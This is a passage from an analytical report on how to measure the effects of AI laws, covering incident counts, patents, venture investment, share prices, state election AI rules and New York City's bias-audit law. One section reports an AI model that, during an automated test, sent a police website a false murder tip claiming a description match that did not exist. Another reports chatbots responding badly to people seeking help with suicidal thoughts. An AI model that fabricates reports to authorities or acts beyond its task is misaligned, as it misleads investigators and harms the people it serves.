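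Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly when Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined estimates of total chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. By their estimate, conversations with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations seeking this support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for rough margins of error, they gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

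*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, tried to measure incidents relative to use for the most advanced AI as a whole. It built an incident index from AIID entries, lawsuits, and safety disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its use index combined the number of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level. When the researchers left out any one data source, that figure ranged from 11% to 31%.

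This is reasonable evidence that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but weak evidence that AI became five times safer. The incident index includes banned accounts and removed content, which partly measure how hard a company looks for misuse. The result also depends heavily on which measure of incidents is divided by which measure of use. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% in the one year with data. Trout and colleagues give no breakdown by country, so the index cannot be used to compare AI regimes.

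Dividing harm by use can also hide a law's benefit. If a country bans a dangerous application, use and harm may both fall by 90%, leaving harm per use unchanged. A study of a ban should measure total harm, while a study of testing requirements could reasonably use harm per query or per decision.

### Which country does an incident belong to?

If a French bank uses an American company's model and wrongly rejects a customer in Morocco, the incident could count for any of the three countries. The AIID lists the developer, the deployer (whoever puts the system to use) and the people harmed, but a researcher still has to decide whose country to count. The OECD monitor lets users filter incidents by country, and anyone using the filter should check which of the three locations it reflects.

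Which country an incident should be assigned to depends on the law. For a law that requires developers to test models before release, the developer's country may matter most, although the AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. A law on how employers use hiring software should be judged by incidents at employers in the country that passed it. For a law that gives people rights against AI decisions, the victim's country is probably best. Assigning every incident to the developer's country would give the United States a large share, including harm that American law was never meant to prevent.

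Incident reports sometimes don't identify the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents with neither known involved deepfakes, so a count by developer would leave out much of the harm that deepfake laws target. Even when reports name the companies, coders can disagree about their roles. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents, chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it.

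### Incidents that surface late

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip mentioned seeing someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

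Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described the case without naming the police department.

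A count of July's incidents made in September would not have included this one. To the police it was one more spam message, and probably only Anthropic could have traced it to an AI model. Nobody was hurt, so the case also falls far below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Delays between an incident and its disclosure make the most recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 40 incidents from each month eventually become public, but half of them take more than three months to surface. Three months after a law takes effect, incidents will seem to have halved even if the law did nothing. Comparing the country with another that has the same delays would correct the error, unless the law made companies disclose sooner. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only incidents that became public within a fixed time after they happened, such as 90 days.

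The date in a database can also misplace an incident as before or after a law took effect. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, 865 had no recorded start date, so the researchers used the date under which the database listed them. The July tip could then appear as an October incident.

### Disasters that have not happened

Some AI laws aim mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills many people. A count of zero says little about whether they work. If each observation has an independent probability *p* of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in *n* observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

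**p ≈ 3 / n**

Suppose 30 developers work under a strict law for two years without a catastrophe. That gives 60 developer-years, so the risk could still be as high as 3/60, or 5% per developer per year. The estimate would be the same for 30 developers in a country with no law who also went two years without a catastrophe. Showing that the yearly risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

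The actual situation is worse because the observations are not independent. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could cause failures in many places at once. The models also change quickly, so a safe year with an older model is weak evidence about the safety of a more capable one.

Counts of ordinary incidents do not measure the risk of a very large one. A law could reduce the number of small failures, and so lower the total, even as the risk of a very large failure rose. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst recorded cases have grown more serious, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

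### Studies that connect incidents with legal rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared incidents with nine provisions from the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. They started with 1,365 AIID records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. For the remaining 480, they searched the reports and database fields for signs that companies had done what the provisions require.

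In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product's release. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report. In 99.6% of all incidents, there was no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

These figures show how often public accounts mention what the provisions call for, not how often companies broke the law. A news article about a faulty product has little reason to mention an impact assessment, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be missing because of how incidents were reported. Many of the incidents also happened before the AI Act existed or fell outside its scope, and its monitoring duty for high-risk systems has not started yet.

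The study also cannot show whether the provisions reduce harm. All its cases are incidents, so it has no information about companies that followed the rules and had no incidents. It does not compare places or periods that had the rules with those that did not.

Of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% met the AI Act's monitoring provision at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. The researchers used how an incident was detected as part of their test for monitoring, so an incident that a company found itself was likely to pass. Much of the gap may therefore come from the coding, which would weaken it as evidence that monitoring works.

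Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to studying change over time. They matched incidents with the risks that companies listed on American stock markets must disclose to investors, using 18,229 filings from 328 companies. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

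The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Several major rules arrived in that period, including the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Allmendinger and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these events with their data. Disclosure of many types of risk rose together after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they suspect a common cause rather than any single rule.

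None of these studies regresses incident counts on a score of AI law, and such a study may not exist yet. Mengesha and colleagues say that even finding data that fit the period of a single policy would be hard.

### Better measures

Near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing serious harm, are much more common than disasters, so they give researchers more to compare. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the system through which American aviation workers report safety problems to NASA. Anonymity would ease the fear of lawsuits, but the number of reports would still depend on people's willingness to report.

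Audits could correct for that. An auditor would draw a random sample of a company's system logs, find the events that met the reporting rules, and check how many the company had reported. In the earlier example, audits would have shown that 10% of these events were reported before the law and 20% after it. Dividing the counts by those shares gives 10 / 0.1 = 100 and 16 / 0.2 = 80, the true numbers. The auditor needs access to the logs in both periods, so the audits would have to begin before the law takes effect.

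For harms that are common or private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data. A yearly survey could ask the same questions in several countries, such as whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of the respondent. A new reporting duty for companies would not directly change the answers, although publicity about the law might make people more aware of the problem.

Researchers can also choose one regulated sector and measure an outcome that authorities already record. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mines already had to report injuries to a federal regulator, so the researchers had data from before the change. For AI, the outcome might be crashes per mile for driverless taxis or missed cancers per thousand scans.

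Such records avoid the attribution filter because they include harm whether or not anyone blames AI for it. But AI may cause only a small part of the harm they record. If AI errors account for 2% of missed cancers, a law that halves those errors will reduce the total by 1%, which ordinary variation between hospitals would easily hide. Driverless taxis are a better place to start, because the AI does all the driving and companies can record every mile.

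## Evidence on investment and innovation

Researchers have much better records of investment and innovation than of AI incidents. Patent offices, stock exchanges and venture-capital databases were collecting data long before anyone proposed an AI law, which gives researchers many earlier years for comparison. The first studies of the EU's AI Act use these sources. None of them scores the law, and they mostly measure what happened around the Commission's proposal of April 2021, more than three years before the Act entered into force.

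### AI patents around the 2021 proposal

The broadest test so far, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), counts applications to the European Patent Office in the fields that three sets of EU rules target: privacy technology for the GDPR, green technology for the European Green Deal, and core AI for the AI Act. Core AI covers neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning, with about 102,000 patents in all.

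For the AI Act, Tomić and Dragičević compared applications in 2021 with the yearly average for 2016–2020. Applications grew by 97.9% in the EU, 78.6% in the United States and 102.3% in the rest of the world. They conclude that the EU outperformed the United States after the Act.

These numbers can't show much about the Act's effect. The "after" period is a single year, and nearly four months of it came before the proposal. A patent filed in 2021 also usually comes from research that began earlier. AI patenting was rising fast everywhere, and an average for 2016–2020 roughly represents 2018, so much of the growth happened before the proposal.

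The choice of patent office may also make Europe's results look better than they were. American companies usually patent at home first and apply in Europe only if they want protection there. If the proposal had made the European market less attractive to them, they would have filed fewer European applications, and the EU would have seemed to pull ahead.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic EU from the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland. The real EU's core-AI share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's, but with a p-value of 0.583, a gap like this could easily be chance. They accept that they can't make strong claims from one year of data.

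They suggest that companies respond to years of policy signals rather than to a single date. A running count of EU policy documents on AI closely follows the number of European AI patents, and once they include it, the proposal itself adds nothing significant. But a running count can only go up, so almost anything else that rose over the same years, such as the number of machine-learning papers, might fit as well.

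Even a genuine rise in patents might not be due to regulation, because the EU was also spending more on technology, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević found a correlation above 0.95 between the regulation and their measure of this spending, and say they cannot separate their effects. The patent data are evidence against a sudden collapse in European AI research in 2021, but few people had predicted one.

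A narrower study, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026), also used the date of the announcement. It examined approvals of AI medical devices, patents for AI healthcare products and venture funding for AI healthcare companies over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except for a difference in average values between EU and non-EU countries in OECD data.

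In a sector this small, a moderate fall in approvals could go undetected. The EU's much broader Medical Device Regulation also began to apply in May 2021, a month after the AI proposal, so their effects would have been hard to separate. Device makers have no high-risk duties under the AI Act until August 2028. The finding is therefore evidence against an early panic among device makers and investors, but it can't show what effect the duties will have.

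### Privacy patents and the quality filter

The GDPR should be easier to study because it has applied since 2018 and came without large subsidies for privacy technology. Tomić and Dragičević compared privacy patents from 2015–2017 with those from 2019–2022, first for all patents and then for those they class as high quality.

| Privacy patents | EU growth | US growth | EU minus US |
|---|---|---|---|
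| All | 22.6% | 47.4% | −24.8 points |
| "High quality" only | 70.9% | 44.2% | +26.7 points |

The result reverses. Tomić and Dragičević think regulation may discourage low-value defensive patents while leaving serious research unaffected, or even encouraging it. If they are right, the GDPR improved European innovation.

But their filter measures quality only indirectly, by keeping patents whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors come from at least three. The same invention would pass if its inventors worked in Paris, Munich and Milan but fail if they worked in Boston, Austin and Seattle. If European research teams simply became more international after 2018, the filter would record a rise in quality. A better test would count how often later patents cite each one, or how long its owner keeps paying to renew it.

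In the synthetic control for all privacy patents, the EU is 4.6 points below its comparison (p = 0.25). Tomić and Dragičević also report signs that the EU and its comparison countries were not on parallel trends before the GDPR. It is therefore unclear whether the GDPR raised or lowered privacy innovation, and the answer depends on which patents a researcher counts.

### The Draghi report and the research gap

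In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's competitiveness that has shaped much of the debate. He names regulatory burden as one of the main causes of Europe's lag and argues that compliance diverts companies' resources from research to documentation.

Tomić and Dragičević tested this using research and development spending, which averaged 2.22% of national income in the EU and 3.55% in the United States in 2021–2023. They used data on 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how much of the long-run gap each of six factors explains.

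| Factor | Share of the EU–US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Size of high-tech industry | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Availability of venture capital | 12% |
| Size and integration of the market | 8% |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% (margin of error −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The last figure does not concern AI law, so it is weaker evidence against Draghi's argument than it looks. Its stringency measure is the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which covers the whole economy and records things like state ownership and barriers to starting a business. Even the strictest AI law in the world would barely change a country's score. The data also end in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act.

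The shares add up to about 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors, so the 1.7% is not a portion of a 100% total. The overlap matters because regulation can act through the other factors. If strict rules deter venture investors, the loss appears under venture capital. Regulation also contributes to fragmentation, since differing national rules help divide the EU market. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, a 2024 report by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, argued that European companies struggle to grow because the EU is divided into 27 national markets.

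The claim that regulation explains most of the research gap still looks weak. Europe trailed the United States long before it had an AI law, and the gap did not widen faster after any of the three sets of rules. The EU AI Act Newsletter argues that the AI Act is unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag in AI because many of its provisions have not taken effect. In a brief quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the Commission's research centre also accepts that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" about the Act's burdens.

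### What share prices did in April 2021

Share prices can register an effect before a law applies, because investors try to anticipate future profits. Economists measure this with a kind of event study that looks at the days around an announcement:

**abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement**

If the market rises by 1% and a stock that normally moves with it rises by 3%, the stock's abnormal return is 2%. When many companies affected by the same news have abnormal returns on the same day, the news is a likely cause.

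*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, applies this method to the April 2021 proposal. Companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and hired AI staff faster had higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for companies with a stable and concentrated EU presence, and for those with earlier compliance experience. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect.

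The paper's explanation is "jurisdictional capital", the idea that experience with EU regulation is an asset that helps a company cope with new rules. A bank that already has a compliance department in Frankfurt can adapt to the AI Act more cheaply than a newcomer. The companies with this advantage also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less presence there.

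This finding shows which companies gained relative to others, but not the overall effect. The gap would be three percentage points whether the experienced companies gained 1% and the rest lost 2%, or the experienced companies gained 3% and the rest gained nothing. A higher share price may also mean that investors expected fewer competitors, which would benefit shareholders but not necessarily customers.

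Investors in 2021 were also reacting to a proposal that lacked the special rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. Because a draft had leaked about a week before the official announcement, some of the reaction may have come earlier.

### American venture capital after the GDPR

The best-designed evidence on investment concerns the GDPR. Venture capital, money invested in young companies in return for part ownership, has averaged about 0.2% of national income a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, so European startups rely partly on American investors. An early study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), found that the law had hurt investment in EU startups relative to American ones.

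*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare American investors' deals in Europe with European investors' deals in the United States, before and after the GDPR began to apply. Deals in the EU with an American lead investor fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the other direction, and the amounts invested fell by 13.2%. The decline was larger for startups that depended on data and for those that had never raised venture capital before.

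Jia and colleagues found no significant effect on investment when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but did find one when it began to apply in May 2018. If investors treat AI law the same way, studies that date the AI Act from its 2021 proposal start measuring its effect years too early. The GDPR's effect also faded, from a drop of as much as 26% in deals involving American investors in the first ten months to about 15% at the end of 2019.

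The paper puts the lost American investment at $1.58 billion a year, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to $3 billion. The paper also reports an increase in deals that American and European investors made together, giving it as 37% in one place and 37 percentage points in another. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary for general readers, repeats the percentage-point figure, but the coefficient in the paper's results is too small to support it. In the type of model the researchers used, that coefficient can raise the probability of a joint deal by at most about 8 percentage points.

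A revised version has a stronger design and replaces the earlier headline figures. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a triple difference, which adds industries that use less data as another comparison:

**(change in data-heavy EU industries − change in other EU industries) − (the same difference in the United States)**

Subtracting the other EU industries removes anything that affected all European startups equally, such as uncertainty about Brexit. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone.

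The 19.2% does not measure how much investment Europe lost. Some American investors may have joined rounds with European partners instead, and others may have put the money into American startups. Suppose data-heavy industries in Europe and the United States each start with 100 rounds, and investors move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe falls to 90 and the United States rises to 110. If nothing changes in other industries, the estimate is (−10 − 0) − (10 − 0) = −20 rounds, twice what Europe lost.

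### Deterrence, redirection or certainty

People who argue about regulation and investment tend to hold one of three views, each of which makes different predictions.

| View | Investment under the new law | Investment elsewhere | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation deters investment | Falls | Changes little | Companies outside the law's reach |
| Regulation redirects investment | Falls in some activities and rises in others | May rise as money moves | Companies and places suited to the new rules |
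| Regulation raises investment through certainty | Rises once the rules are clear | Changes little | Companies that clearly comply |

Campaigners often cite the GDPR as evidence that regulation deters investment. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that venture investment in European technology companies has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the law. It also puts the transatlantic funding gap at $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. That total includes three years before the GDPR applied, and Europe's venture market was already much smaller. In Jia and colleagues' data, a fall of 26% was the low point for deals involving American investors, not a lasting drop in all venture capital.

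Companies also report a burden. The App Association, an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms. It blames "regulate first" policies in the EU and the United Kingdom for slower access to advanced models and higher costs. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, however, so the AI Act cannot be the whole cause.

In theory, a strict law can redirect activity because a company can try to escape it through another jurisdiction instead of adapting its product, as *AI regulation* describes. A law can also attract activity that it makes more useful. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that more data centres opened in some countries after laws restricted sending personal data abroad. Openings of cryptocurrency data centres, which such laws do not affect, did not change, so a general construction boom is a less likely explanation.

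Critics of EU regulation expect researchers to move as well. Il Sole 24 Ore cites a February 2026 study from Northwestern University warning that European startups might relocate their research. Tomić and Dragičević dispute that there is a brain drain, because in 2022 about 98 AI patents had an inventor in the United States and an owner in the EU, compared with 77 the other way round. But their data classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as an American inventor, and the comparison largely misses the people who left. The EU's net gain by this measure also fell, from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

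Supporters of the certainty argument say that investors dislike uncertainty about the rules more than the rules themselves. The EU's adoption of a single crypto law in 2023 offers one test. Soares (2026) compared European crypto startups with others in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and found that the law raised quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding showed no significant change. However, American regulators sued several large crypto exchanges in 2023, and Hong Kong brought in its own licensing rules, so part of the gap may reflect those changes rather than the EU law.

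*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also points to the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which selected companies test new products under supervision. Their funding rose by 15%, and they were 50% more likely to raise capital. But a sandbox gives companies help and attention from a regulator, so it is quite different from a new duty backed by fines. The paper also offers "early data from AI-specific regulation", but there it cites a survey of investors about digital assets.

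Technical standards may provide certainty without imposing a legal duty. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) relates AI standards from international committees to company investment. A simple correlation would have been misleading because a growing industry probably writes more standards, so the study needed something that changed the number of standards for reasons unrelated to companies' plans.

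When temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council change hands, committees led by the council's permanent members issue noticeably more or fewer AI standards, perhaps because governments trade favours. Canayaz and Wang therefore used the council's membership to predict the number of standards, then related the predicted number to investment. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) in standards from American-led committees raised R&D at the average American company by 0.24 standard deviations, relative to companies in other countries that lead committees.

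The effect depended on the standards' subject. Standards on machine learning raised capital spending by 0.22 standard deviations and those on exchanging data raised R&D by 0.12, but privacy standards cut R&D by 0.61. The estimates assume that the council's membership affects companies only through AI standards, which is hard to believe because the council also votes on sanctions and wars, and its temporary members receive more foreign aid. The contrast between technical and privacy standards is plausible, but the estimates of its size are unreliable.

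The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI could help distinguish between the three views. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that many companies welcomed the extra time when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, while others worried about waiting longer for final standards. If the duties deter investment, companies that make high-risk AI should have gained value on the news. If experience with EU rules is an asset, the companies that benefited in 2021 should have lost some of their advantage. The Commission proposed changes to other digital laws at the same time, which would complicate the test.

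Nobody seems to have published this test, or a comparable study of investment under South Korea's AI Basic Act or the American state laws. Most of those laws have been in force for less than a year or have not yet taken effect.

### Why the measures disagree

The same law can push patents, venture deals, share prices and research spending in different directions. Suppose a country requires outside audits of AI hiring software. Investors expect small competitors to give up, so the share prices of large vendors rise within days. Venture capital for new vendors falls over the next year. Research spending rises because some of the extra testing counts as development. Patent filings hardly change for several years because any inventions from new research take that long to appear. Researchers who each measured a different one of these outcomes could come to different conclusions about the law.

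Tomić and Dragičević's figures around the AI Act show a similar pattern. Core AI patents grew faster in the EU, but R&D as a share of national income grew by 10.5% in the United States and only 4.4% in the EU. The R&D figures cover every industry, so they don't contradict the patent figures, but campaigners on either side could cite only the figure that supports their case.

Share prices are hard to interpret because they depend on risk as well as expected profit. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that AI brings companies growth opportunities, which lower the return investors demand, and regulatory uncertainty, which raises it. A company that will earn $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million to investors who want a 10% return, but about $111 million to those who accept 9%. A law that settles an uncertain question could therefore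 raise share prices by about a tenth without increasing profits.

A few deals can account for most of the total value of venture capital investment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. It also reports that IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28% in the data for EU member states alone, because most of the larger figure came from a single combination of investor and country. Counting deals instead of adding up their value avoids this problem, but gives a $1 million deal the same weight as a $1 billion one.

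A worldwide boom can also hide a law's effect. By November 2025, AI accounted for nearly half of global venture funding, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). European AI investment could easily rise after the AI Act and still be lower than it would have been without the Act.

### When less investment is a good result

Some laws are meant to reduce investment. If funding for sexual deepfake tools stops after the EU's new ban, the ban is working, but a study of total AI investment would count the drop as a loss.

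For other products, the public loses only the benefit that the deterred investment would have produced beyond what the money can earn elsewhere. Suppose a law deters €200 million of investment that would have been worth €30 million more than its next best use, and also prevents €50 million of harm. The country is €20 million better off, although the headline figure would be €200 million in lost investment.

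The kind of investment matters too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides a general AI model and other companies that build products on it. In the model, a minimum safety requirement for the finished products never reduces the companies' safety spending, but it can raise or lower their profits, and one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. A country could therefore have less total AI investment but more safety spending. Few public statistics separate safety spending from total investment, so a researcher would probably have to ask the companies.

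## Evidence on company and user practices

Researchers can check some practices without asking the companies, for example by looking on a company's website for the safety policy or bias audit that a law requires. This probably makes practices the easiest outcome to test, partly because they tend to change sooner than harm does. Researchers can also choose which companies to check, so their data include companies where nothing went wrong, which an incident database leaves out. The main difficulty is that the practices outsiders can see are often not the ones the law is meant to change.

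### State election laws and AI content

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), a University of Washington study, is the closest thing so far to a full test of AI laws against a practice. The researchers started with 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office in US elections from 2023 to 2025 and collected text and images from their websites, X accounts and campaign emails.

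One study coded each state's law on AI in elections as none, disclosure or prohibition. By the end of 2025, 24 states required labels on certain AI-generated election content, and two, Texas and Minnesota, prohibited it. To measure candidates' use of AI, the researchers ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and used the language model GPT-5.4-mini to judge the images. These tools flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images. Each candidate received a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content), and US House candidates in 2024 averaged 0.062.

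The main regression uses two-way fixed effects, so it compares a state's candidates before and after its law with candidates elsewhere in the same years. It also controls for party, incumbency and campaign funding. The researchers found no usable content for about 45% of the candidates, which left 7,175. Fourteen states changed their legal status in time to provide a before-and-after comparison.

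| Candidates | Difference in score under a state AI law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The researchers rescaled the scores before the regression, but at values this small the differences are nearly the same on the original scale.

The interval in the first row is too wide to show that the laws did nothing. With average scores of about 0.06, it is compatible with anything from the laws eliminating almost all AI content to the laws increasing it by more than a third.

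The federal difference is statistically significant and is more than half the average House candidate's score. Gueorguieva and colleagues call it modest, but it would be a surprisingly large effect for such narrow laws. The result also seems to depend on very few people. Of the 956 federal candidates in the elections they covered, 938 ran in 2024. With state fixed effects, a law that applied to all of a state's federal candidates cannot influence the estimate, so most of the before-and-after comparison must come from a handful of special elections. The result could also be due to chance, since three independent tests, one for each level of office, have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

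The researchers themselves warn that these differences are "not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior".

Another regression in the same study gives a result with the opposite sign. Scores were 0.009 higher under prohibition laws than under no law, a relative increase of about 15%, and 0.003 higher under disclosure laws. This regression relies much more on comparisons between states than the fixed-effects model does. Texas and Minnesota had their prohibitions throughout the study, so the 0.009 difference may only reflect campaigns there using more AI for other reasons. The fixed-effects model removes permanent differences between states, so it also cannot estimate the effect of a prohibition.

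The laws and the outcome score also cover different content. Most of the laws concern "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, and many apply only in the last one to four months before an election. The score counts all AI content, including a chatbot-drafted paragraph about road repairs, but leaves out video, where deepfakes may do the most damage. If 2% of the AI content were deceptive and the laws eliminated all of it, the average score would fall from 0.06 to 0.0588, a change far too small for this study to detect.

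For a disclosure law, a better outcome to measure is whether AI content carries a label. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with images that the detector had flagged, and found no disclosure from either the candidate or the platform. They found one disclosure across all the campaign websites. Labels are therefore rare, but this doesn't show that candidates broke the law, because much of the content was probably not deceptive. The check also did not compare states with and without a law.

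Some of the 505 images may not have been AI-generated. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI. It missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if none were AI-generated, but it flagged only 6.1%. It must therefore have wrongly flagged campaign images at a lower rate, but how much lower is unknown.

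Like random errors in coding laws, detector errors that are equally common in every state make a real effect look smaller. At the error rates from the test, a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of AI images would look like a fall of about 6. The errors could also create a false effect if, for example, campaigns in states with laws switched to newer image generators whose images the detector misses more often.

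Candidates have a reason not to label AI content even where the law requires it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and trustworthy. If only honest campaigns use labels, voters will penalise them rather than the campaigns that hide their use of AI.

### Bias audits in New York City

A study of New York City's Local Law 144 does not need an AI detector, because the law requires employers to post documents on their own websites. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use such a tool. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day. An index of law on the books would score this law highly because it is binding,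 specific and backed by fines.

Few employers seem to have responded at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with a posted audit and 13 with a notice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search, which ran until November 2024, that found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, according to an industry report the paper cites, and such software often includes automated screening.

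These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these criteria. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

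The audits that employers did post are not good evidence of fair hiring either. They report an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one can still comply.

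In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. These audits may underrepresent bad results, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool. Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose another 50 people in the example had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for missing data, many of the audited tools could have ratios below 0.8.

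DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller that found weak enforcement. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, so a low number of complaints did not show that employers were complying.

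The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the agency had gained funding, staff and a data-analysis division, and had made algorithmic decisions a priority.

This is a promising research opportunity because enforcement is changing while the law's text stays the same. If many more of the same employers post audits in 2027, stricter enforcement would be a plausible cause, though researchers would have to rule out a rise in the use of hiring software. They should also save every page they find, because Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers replacing the previous year's audit at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

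### What leading AI developers have to publish

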